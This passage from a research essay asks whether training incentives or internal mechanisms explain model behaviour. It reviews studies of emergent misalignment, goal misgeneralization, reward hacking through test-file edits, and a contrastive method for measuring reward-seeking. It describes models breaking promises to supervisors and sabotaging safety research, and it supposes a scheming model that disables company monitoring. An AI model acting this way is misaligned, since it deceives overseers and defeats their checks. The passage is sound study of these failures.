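A model can also have more than one mechanism for the same behavior. Bali and colleagues note that transformers can have backup circuits that become active only when the main one fails, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a head normally adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and a backup head adds nothing. If researchers remove the first head and the backup starts adding 2.5 points, the score falls by only 0.5. They might conclude that the first head hardly matters, although it normally adds all 3 points. Experiments that measure a part's importance by removing it, including those on unstable heads and universal neurons, may therefore underestimate how much some parts contribute.

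Self-repair also complicates comparisons between seeds. Suppose one model normally uses circuit P and has Q as a backup, while another does the reverse. Researchers who look only at the active circuit will report a different mechanism in each model, even though both models contain the same two circuits. In the coding example, subtracting run A's test-file feature might activate a backup circuit that follows the error message, as run B does. The model would then continue tampering even though the researchers had correctly identified the circuit that originally caused it.

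In the comparison of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, researchers could sometimes change an answer by altering either of two groups of neurons with no neurons in common. Redundancy therefore doesn't always involve a backup that takes over only after a failure.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The broadest claim about recurrence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, concerns whole representations rather than particular features or circuits. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. They reported that representations grow more similar across architectures, and even between image and text models.

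If this is right, it is a problem for incentive explanations as well as for step 2. A model that classifies pictures and one that predicts text have different training incentives. If they still develop similar representations, something they share must explain the similarity, such as the world that both pictures and text describe.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual method inflates similarity scores for wider and deeper models. With n inputs and d numbers per representation, even two unrelated representations get a CKA score that grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so a wider model can seem more similar to others by chance. Depth inflates scores because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer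 models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs, so that they were comparing its representation of one sentence with the other model's representation of a different sentence. They repeated the comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure, such as CKA, largely disappeared.

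Another way to compare two models is to list the k inputs whose representations are most similar to a given input's in each model, then measure what fraction appear on both lists. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, or 1 percent for 10 neighbors among 1,001 inputs, however wide the models are. After the correction, image models and text models still agreed substantially on which inputs were neighbors, but not on the distances between them. For example, two models might both place "violin" next to "cello" and "viola", but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues propose calling this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

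Researchers still disagree about what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale, because one compares which inputs are near each other and the other compares distances. It therefore measures both relations and distances at both scales. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the choice of test inputs also affects how similar two models appear. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone states which differences to ignore. If a comparison ignores every reversible linear transformation, and the models have at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs, it generally can't distinguish any two models. With 500 sentences and 768 dimensions, for example, a perfect match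 would not be evidence that two models are similar. This is the problem of grain again, because the choice of which differences to ignore can guarantee a match.

### What recurs most, and whether shared data explains it

Language models match most consistently in broad functions, such as induction, and in when the components that perform them develop during training. Simple and common features also recur, and models tend to represent the same inputs as similar. Individual neurons and middle-layer attention heads recur much less, and circuits can differ between model families even for a task as simple as comparing numbers. This evidence therefore supports step 2 fairly well for fine descriptions of circuits but poorly for coarse descriptions of basic language processing. Most of it does not cover complex behaviors like tampering.

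Shared data could explain much of the recurrence. Models compared across random seeds have usually been trained on the same text. Wang and colleagues trained their transformer and Mamba models on the Pile, a public collection of text, and split it into the same tokens for both. Their experiment shows that similar features can form in different architectures, but it doesn't show whether they would form without the same data. Released models from different companies probably learned from many of the same web pages.

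Some evidence suggests that features and circuits can recur without identical training data. Trott cites research that found analogous circuits in models trained on different languages. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 models and found that differences in training data, objective, architecture and size did not explain which dimensions recurred. The dimensions that recurred most mainly grouped images by what they showed, such as animals or food. But different collections of photographs show many of the same kinds of objects, and different languages describe the same world, so shared data could still be the cause. A more decisive experiment would train one architecture on collections of text with little subject matter in common and then compare the features. If shared data is the cause, the training incentive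 explains the features too, but, as with the contravariance principle, an explanation based on the incentive then applies to no more models than one based on the features.

This evidence also makes it less plausible that run B in the coding example would lack a test-file feature. Test files are common in code, so a model trained on a lot of code would probably learn to represent them whatever its seed. Even if run B had the feature, its tampering might not depend on it.

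## Whether the same misbehavior has the same internal cause

Most of the circuits that researchers have compared across language models perform ordinary tasks, such as repeating a name or comparing two numbers. The misbehavior they have tried hardest to explain through both training incentives and internal mechanisms is emergent misalignment. As OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes it, training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many others.

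Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6 percent on 48 that they had registered in advance.

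### What the examples reward

Emergent misalignment usually arises from imitation. The developer supplies prompts with example answers, and each training step makes an example answer more probable. The update is the one from the coding example, with a reward of 1 for every answer in the data. Nobody scores the model's own attempts, so the training incentive here is what the data reward, meaning the example answers given their prompts. The prompts matter too. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. (Imitation isn't the only route. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by researchers at OpenAI, also reports the effect after reinforcement learning.)

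An incentive explanation of emergent misalignment works only if the same data produces the same behavior in different models, and often it doesn't. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared training on insecure and secure code in 12 open models, nearly all with two seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed but not the other, and seven showed no clear effect.

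The fine-tuning method can matter as much as the data. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on insecure code. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, led to misaligned answers 0.3 percent of the time. LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains a small add-on, led to 3.4 percent. The add-on's rank limits how many independent changes it can make, and misalignment was highest with the smallest add-ons, at 10.4 percent for rank 1 compared with 1.3 percent for rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training can't build a dedicated routine for insecure code in a small add-on, so it amplifies a malicious "persona" that the model already represents. Yet full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22 percent of the time, so the result depends on both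 the data and the method.

### One direction for several datasets

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a common internal cause in models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets, including bad medical advice. For each model, they averaged the activations on misaligned answers and on aligned ones, and subtracted:

v = average h on misaligned answers − average h on aligned answers

Nadaf reports that the resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. This is very high, because two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

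The researchers then removed the direction, a vector v of length 1, from a model's activations while it answered questions. This replaces each activation h with h − (vᵀh)v, which removes only the component along v. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17 percent to 0.25 percent. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data with differently configured add-ons cut their misalignment by 90 and 78 percent. One internal explanation therefore applied to several models with different training data.

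Soligo and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't show that the models share a whole mechanism. The behavior may have several internal controls. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature for the helpful assistant persona that becomes less active in misaligned models. Increasing the feature's activation brought their misalignment score below 1 percent, without directly removing a misalignment direction.

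### The same attention heads

A shared direction could still come from different components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* using three LoRA fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports recommendations.

They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations toward the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. They ranked 368 heads this way for each of three fine-tuned models, and three heads were in the top five for all of them. If the rankings were random, we would expect about 0.001 heads to appear in all three lists (368 × (5/368)³). Random ranking is a weak baseline, though, because some heads probably influence the direction more than others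 regardless of the fine-tuning data.

Haseeb and Tahir then reverted the contributions of the models' top five heads to those of the original model and had the models answer nine prompts, 16 times each. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, model unchanged | Top five heads reverted | Random heads reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
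| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large in two models. In the medical model, more than half of the misaligned answers remained, and reverting random heads accounted for about a third of the reduction. The answers stayed coherent, so removing the heads didn't simply break the models. But the test used only nine prompts, and two of the five heads in each set aren't shared by all three models.

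In another experiment, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of only the three shared heads in one model with those from another, then measured how strongly the model preferred a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. On average, the replacement outputs restored between 59 and 119 percent of the effect of the model's own outputs. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, although the medical model wrote all the fixed answers, so the test may favor its style.

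These results count against the claim that mechanisms vary, at least in which heads matter. The mechanisms could still differ in finer detail. A head's output depends on its input from earlier layers, so the same head can pass on different information in each model.

### Directions that don't match

The datasets in these experiments are all harmful, but they also share a format in which a user asks for advice and receives bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the shared direction depends on this format. They rewrote the bad medical advice as code, so that a question about donating blood became a request for a function that returns the same bad answer. They also rewrote insecure code as advice, and a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, as code. Changing the format reduced misalignment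 by an average of 52.5 percent, even though the content stayed the same.

The directions also changed. In a Qwen model, the direction from medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the one from unpopular tastes, 0.46 with the one from the same medical advice written as code, and −0.12 with the one from unpopular tastes written as code. In an Olmo model, the direction from medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the one from financial advice and −0.04 with the one from insecure code.

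Drake and Eberstadt found even less agreement between datasets, and different pairs agreed most. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. After they corrected for this, the similarity between financial advice and extreme sports fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest remaining similarity was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice, which had almost nothing in common in Olmo. So which datasets look similar depends on the model and on how similarity is measured. Related directions can also have low similarity. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's preferences under different personas, and probes with dissimilar weights still worked on one another's personas.

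Interventions are better evidence. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the direction derived from that training reduced misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction derived from insecure-code training raised them to 15.28 percent. Drake and Eberstadt similarly cut a Qwen model's misaligned answers from about 21 to 10 percent by removing its own medical direction, while removing the insecure-code direction didn't help. It isn't clear why removing the insecure-code direction made the Olmo model worse, but removal erases whatever the model represents along that direction, which may have included something that restrained the misbehavior.

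An engineer therefore can't assume that a direction found in one misaligned model will repair another, even if both came from the same original model. But this supports multiple realizability less than it seems to, because the argument from coverage requires a single training incentive, and bad medical advice and insecure code are different data and so different incentives. The closest test is to repeat the training on the same data with new seeds. When Drake and Eberstadt did this for insecure code, the corrected similarities between the seeds' directions were 0.75 to 0.84, far higher than those between datasets, so the internal cause was mostly the same when the dataset, method and original model were fixed.

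### Distance to the training data

Li and colleagues propose explaining emergent misalignment by how close a prompt is to the training data. They run the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, on all the training prompts and average its activations to get a center, μ. The distance of a new prompt x is then

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

where h(x) is the original model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Suppose a question about headaches has a cosine of 0.8 with the center of the medical data and a request to translate a sentence has a cosine of 0.3. Their distances are 0.2 and 0.7, so fine-tuning on bad medical advice should corrupt the answer about headaches more.

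The researchers tested this with 822 prompts from public chatbot conversations that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They fine-tuned six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families on insecure code or bad advice, which gave 12 combinations of model and dataset. Another language model scored how harmful the answers were. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. It was close to zero for the original models, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

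The correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. If individual scores vary randomly by 30 points around the trend, averages of 20 vary by only about 7 points (30/√20), which makes the trend much easier to see. They also reported the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

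Another possible explanation is that the prompts closest to the advice datasets are also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. But open-endedness can't fully explain the relation between distance and harm, because the same relation appeared for insecure code, where distance and open-endedness were not strongly linked.

The method fails when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Adding a few random tokens to a question often made the answers much more or less harmful, but the correlation with distance was between −0.12 and −0.06, and for paraphrases it was between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to predict harmfulness did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. However, fitting it requires scores from the misaligned model, so nobody could use it to predict a dataset's effects before training on it.

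#### Why the distance account is a hybrid

The distance account is a training explanation because it traces the misbehavior to the examples the model imitated rather than to a circuit. But the examples alone aren't enough to calculate the distance, which depends on how the original model represents them. One dataset can be close to a prompt in one model and far from it in another, in which case the same incentive would lead to different behavior. Only a measurement inside the model would reveal this in advance, so the account lacks methodological autonomy.

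*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of a similar mixture. A model's activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterward. These activations can't be the only factor, since fine-tuning the same model on different datasets changed which questions it answered badly.

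We may be able to judge closeness without examining the model's internals. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spreads more readily between prompts that set the same task than between prompts on the same topic. For example, on tutoring prompts about many topics, models trained on misaligned tutoring misbehaved more than models trained on misaligned critiques. Anyone can classify prompts by task, so if these labels predicted harm as well as activations do, the internal measurement would be convenient but unnecessary, and the explanation would be much closer to one based purely on incentives.

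A prompt's distance from the training data predicts whether it will get a harmful answer, while a direction is part of what produces that answer. The two accounts conflict only if someone claims that a single direction causes emergent misalignment in general. Li and colleagues also reject the idea that these models acquire an evil persona, because models they instructed to be evil showed no consistent relation between distance and harm. But fine-tuning could amplify a persona feature more strongly on prompts near the training data, which would also make harm depend on distance.

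### What the models inherit

Soligo and colleagues' models all began as the same released model, and so did Haseeb and Tahir's. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so the three shared heads are the same heads with small additions. The similarity may come from common ancestry, as it does among mammal brains, because the original Qwen model may already have used these heads to represent bad advice or bad characters.

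Nadaf provides direct evidence of inheritance. Nadaf had a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and no harmful fine-tuning read the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. For each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code), these differences defined a subspace of four directions. The subspaces overlapped by 51 percent on average, compared with 0.08 percent for random ones.

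Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while continuously removing the shared part of these subspaces from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared part to the model without harmful fine-tuning produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers. So a structure that existed before the harmful training can produce the misbehavior, and blocking that structure can prevent it. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have taken away the ability to play any bad character.

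Some of this structure probably dates from pretraining, when the model learned to predict text. The "toxic persona" feature in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* came from a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from GPT-4o before the model was made into a chatbot. The feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked the activation directions for traits such as evil through the pretraining of one open model, OLMo-3, and repeated the analysis on another, Apertus. Nadaf notes that directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model, even though their cosine similarity to the final directions was only about 0.3.

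If models inherit the shared mechanism from a common original, a circuit explanation is useful for every model derived from that original, and there can be many. But inheritance gives no reason to expect the same circuit in a model with different ancestors. It also weakens a simple incentive explanation, because the harmful examples would only activate something that earlier training had built. A full account of the history would have to include the incentive in pretraining, which rewards accurate prediction of a villain's lines.

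### Looking for the cause in unrelated models

A convincing test would start with models from separate pretraining runs and fine-tune them on the same harmful data with the same method. The models would all need to become broadly misaligned and give similarly harmful answers to the same questions. Separately trained models may arrange the same features differently, so researchers would then need to use ordinary text to translate one model's misalignment direction into another's activations. If the misalignment has the same internal cause in both models, removing the translated direction should reduce it nearly as much as removing the model's own direction, and much more than removing a random direction of equal size. If the random direction worked about as well, the reduction could come from disturbing the model in general.

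*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) comes closest to this test. Syed fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on insecure code and counted how many of 115 prompts drew answers with stray code. Subtracting each model's own activation direction reduced the count by 21 to 51, with the largest drop in Llama, from 83 to 32. Subtracting random directions of the same size had almost no effect in three of the families, and the result for Gemma was borderline.

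Directions translated from another family reduced the count by between 13 and 46 in six of the 12 pairings. Qwen's direction lowered Llama's count from 79 to 33, nearly as much as Llama's own direction did. But in all six pairings, at least one control, such as a random or perpendicular direction, had a comparable effect, so the reductions are not evidence that the families share a direction.

These results aren't good evidence that the families differ, either. Syed fitted each translation to only 115 prompts, which is few for activations with more than a thousand dimensions, and a poor translation would hide a real match. Simpler directions can be translated better: when *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) translated directions for individual words between model families, the right word ranked first among 2,500 candidates at least 96.9 percent of the time in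 late layers. Stray code is also a poor measure of broad misalignment, since a model can add code to an answer about the weather without any malice.

Other comparisons also found similarities between models, but at a coarser level. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Models that learned from similar stories could develop similar features without a shared pretrained model, although features with similar descriptions may not work the same way. Persona effects in general carry over only partly between models. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize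 in Language Models?* (2026), the effects in one model typically explained 47 percent of those in another. The highest figure, 70 percent, was for predicting effects in Llama-3.1 from those in Tülu, which was built on the same pretrained model.

The four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) are promising for a better test. They had different pretraining data, some of it chosen to encourage good behavior, and all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. If their directions matched after translation, inheritance from a single checkpoint couldn't explain the match. If they didn't match, this would be close to the kind of case required for the argument from coverage.

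For now, an engineer who finds emergent misalignment in a new model family can reuse the methods from earlier studies but not the results. Averaging and subtracting activations gave a useful direction in all four model families Syed studied, and distance to the training data predicted harm in all three that Li and colleagues studied. Both methods required new measurements inside each model.

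## Whether the incentive settles how a model behaves outside training

Step 1 of the argument for incentive explanations is that one training incentive yields the same behavior in every model. This is easiest to confirm on tasks like those in training, but people also use models on other tasks, where models that looked identical can behave differently.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the early language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier that turns BERT's activations into an answer.

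On new examples of the same kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two copies gave the same answer about 93 percent of the time. McCoy and colleagues then gave them a diagnostic test that a model fails if it takes the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. Such a model will conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

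The copies performed reasonably consistently on five of the diagnostic test's six main categories. The training had settled how they would handle most of the new sentences, but no one could tell from their ordinary scores where it had not.

The differences were visible in the weights. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took pairs of the same 100 models, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and tested mixtures of the two:

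θ(α) = α · θ₁ + (1 − α) · θ₂

If the mixtures do the training task about as well as the originals for every α between 0 and 1, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of low error. If the error rises along the way, a barrier separates them. Models that relied on shared words mostly lay in one basin, and models sensitive to sentence structure lay in another. On the related task of spotting duplicate questions, models near the edge of the shortcut basin sometimes drifted out of it, but those near the center became more firmly settled with further training. Longer training therefore probably wouldn't have made all the copies alike.

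Juneja and colleagues measured the barriers using only the ordinary task, yet the basins predicted how well a model did on the diagnostic test. The incentive couldn't have predicted these differences, since it was the same for every copy. The comparison uses all the weights at once, so it doesn't identify a circuit. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports the same pattern in other models. Changing the starting weights or data order didn't affect accuracy on familiar inputs, but in the most extreme case either change could shift accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by more than 90 percent.

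### The agent that ran right

In another well-known case, the copies behave like one another but not as their designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the coin was placed randomly instead, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

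An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so success rates can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small advantage may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues saw the same behavior with several seeds, so in a sense step 1 holds even outside training. But the incentive doesn't explain what the agents did. In every training level, an agent that seeks the coin earns the same reward as one that seeks the right-hand end, so the incentive favors neither. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier given the biases of the model and the training algorithm, and those biases aren't part of the incentive.

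The agents became much better at pursuing the coin when it was randomly placed in just 2 percent of the training levels. Suppose an agent that runs right hits a randomly placed coin 55 percent of the time. Its average reward in training would then be 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91 points, compared with 10 for an agent that always gets the coin. A difference of less than 1 percent seems to have been enough to change the agents' behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar remedy, in which coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the training levels produced an agent that could find them anywhere.

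Once the training data distinguished between the two goals, the incentive strongly influenced which one the agents learned. The hard part is including the right data. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) requires that levels that would expose a wrong goal be available for training, and that the reward be correct on them, but nobody has to know in advance which levels those are or which wrong goal an agent might learn.

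Agents trained with different random seeds can also behave alike on one test and differently on another. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made them choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents usually went to the gem, as if they had learned the color and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most of these agents also preferred the gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, although only their seeds differed.

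Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this to the agents receiving images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow shows up in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. They think agents that had relied on the red channel went to the gem, while those that had relied on the green channel went to the green line. The reward didn't depend on which channel an agent used, so it did not lead them all to use the same one.

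Some differences between seeds are also too rare to show up in a few training runs. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained only ten agents would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing this combination.

### Three motives for one behavior

With language models, people worry less about coins than about motives. A motive here is the outcome that a model's choices depend on. Researchers who study how training selects for motives distinguish three kinds, all of which can produce the behavior that training rewards most:

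- A reward-seeking model aims at reward itself, or at something close to it, such as a high score from the grader.
- A scheming model aims at long-term power, and behaves well in training because this helps it reach deployment with its goals intact.
- A model with a bundle of proxies aims at various things that happened to earn reward, such as making tests pass or pleasing the user.

All three would tamper with tests in the coding example. Suppose a company then uses the model on a project where nobody runs the tests, but a manager reads every change. A reward-seeking model might write code that looks convincing to the manager. A model with a bundle of proxies might still edit tests whenever its repairs fail. A scheming model might make excellent repairs for months, then disable the company's monitoring when it could gain from doing so. The training incentive is the same in all three cases,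 so someone who knows only the incentive can't predict which will happen.

The differences may grow as models become more capable. A skilled reward-seeking model has a reason to find new ways of controlling its score, while a bundle of proxies that fits the training tasks is less likely to produce competent plans of a kind the model has never needed. The theory that varied training favors reward-seeking is meant to predict the motive from the training, but it relies on assumptions about how skills transfer. The three motives also leave out how models' aims change when models reflect on them, keep memories or communicate with one another, and these changes could matter more than any of the three.

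A motive is a property of the finished model, not of its training. But two models could have the same motive and different circuits, so a behavior that the incentive doesn't determine may not require an explanation in terms of circuits.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test for one of these motives without looking at circuits. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a model that follows the developer's wishes behave identically. The researchers separate them by changing the beliefs:

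1. They pick a choice that comes up often in code and has no right answer. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.
2. They have a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos, articles and transcripts, from a fictional world. In this world, OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops.
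3. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each one uses comprehensions.

Let R(G, D′) be the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the developer prefers loops, and let R(G′, D) be the rate when it is the other way around. The measure is

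gap = R(G, D′) − R(G′, D)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that follows the developer would have a negative gap, and one with fixed coding habits would have a gap near zero.

The documents have to give the grader and someone else opposing preferences. If they described only the grader's preference, a model might infer that users share it and change its code to please them. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was also trained on documents saying that EU law favored comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and began using comprehensions. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's also removes effects that are the same in both, such as any increase in comprehensions caused by reading so much about them.

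Højmark and colleagues convert each rate R to its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before averaging over tasks. A rise from 50 to 59 percent adds 0.36 on this scale, while a rise from 90 to 99 percent adds 2.40. Without this conversion, a model that already used comprehensions 90 percent of the time could hardly show a large gap.

#### Checking the method on known cases

The researchers first tried the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained each version to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the party each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, which the researchers attribute mainly to its training rather than to the measurement.

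They then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained with rewards for passing unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files, so they are close to real versions of the coding example. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 after this training. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 points to 15.

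The two models learned the same hack from the same kind of reward, but the grader's supposed coding preferences affected gpt-oss-120b far more than Kimi K2.5. Part of the difference may be an artifact, since the documents were about OpenAI, which didn't make Kimi K2.5. But Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster. A developer who sees a model edit its tests therefore doesn't know how much the rest of its behavior depends on the grader.

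#### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other. The rise was clearest on short Python tasks and on tasks that involved a promise, and smaller and less certain on tasks with a moral dilemma and on longer programming exercises.

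The researchers also replaced the coding choices with a choice about honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needs the tool to complete the task. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and the leadership demands honesty. In the documents for the other copy, these roles are reversed. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

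| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. An ordinary honesty test could therefore rank either checkpoint higher, depending on which behavior the models believed the grader rewarded. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

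Both checkpoints come from the same run, so the type of reward alone doesn't explain why they differ, and the amount of training matters too. The result comes from that run alone, and mostly from short tasks. A small gap is hard to interpret because a model may fail to recall the documents during a task. The method also can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from a scheming one, since both follow the grader as long as its judgment matters to them.

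Looking inside the model might help answer questions that behavior can't settle. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during Claude Fable 5's training, and that steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. But Højmark and colleagues' own experiments show that researchers can learn a lot about a model's motive by changing its beliefs and watching its behavior.

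### The same hacks under a different prompt

Reward hacking can also lead to broader misbehavior, and the extent of that misbehavior can change while the reward and the hack stay the same. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models learned to hack and then misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. When the training prompts described reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still hacked but did not develop the broader misalignment.

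Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and the prompt included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. They trained five models in each condition. Models that learned to hack without the permissive prompt became clearly more misaligned. Models trained with that prompt also learned to hack, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to.

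Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, did not find this benefit. Average misalignment was highest in models whose prompt asked them to hack, though they agree that misalignment was too rare in most of their tests to support a firm conclusion. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes their work as showing that the models learned to hack consistently, but that broader misalignment did not appear reliably across models or runs. Step 1 therefore holds well for hacking but poorly for the broader misalignment that can follow from it.

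The permissive prompt is part of the training incentive, so an explanation based on incentives can include it. But the hacks earn the same reward with or without the prompt, so the explanation must also account for why one sentence matters so much. The usual answer is that the model learned in pretraining to associate cheating with bad characters, and that permission makes cheating look less like something a bad character would do. If so, the prompt's effect depends on associations the model had before this training began.

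### Describing the training more fully

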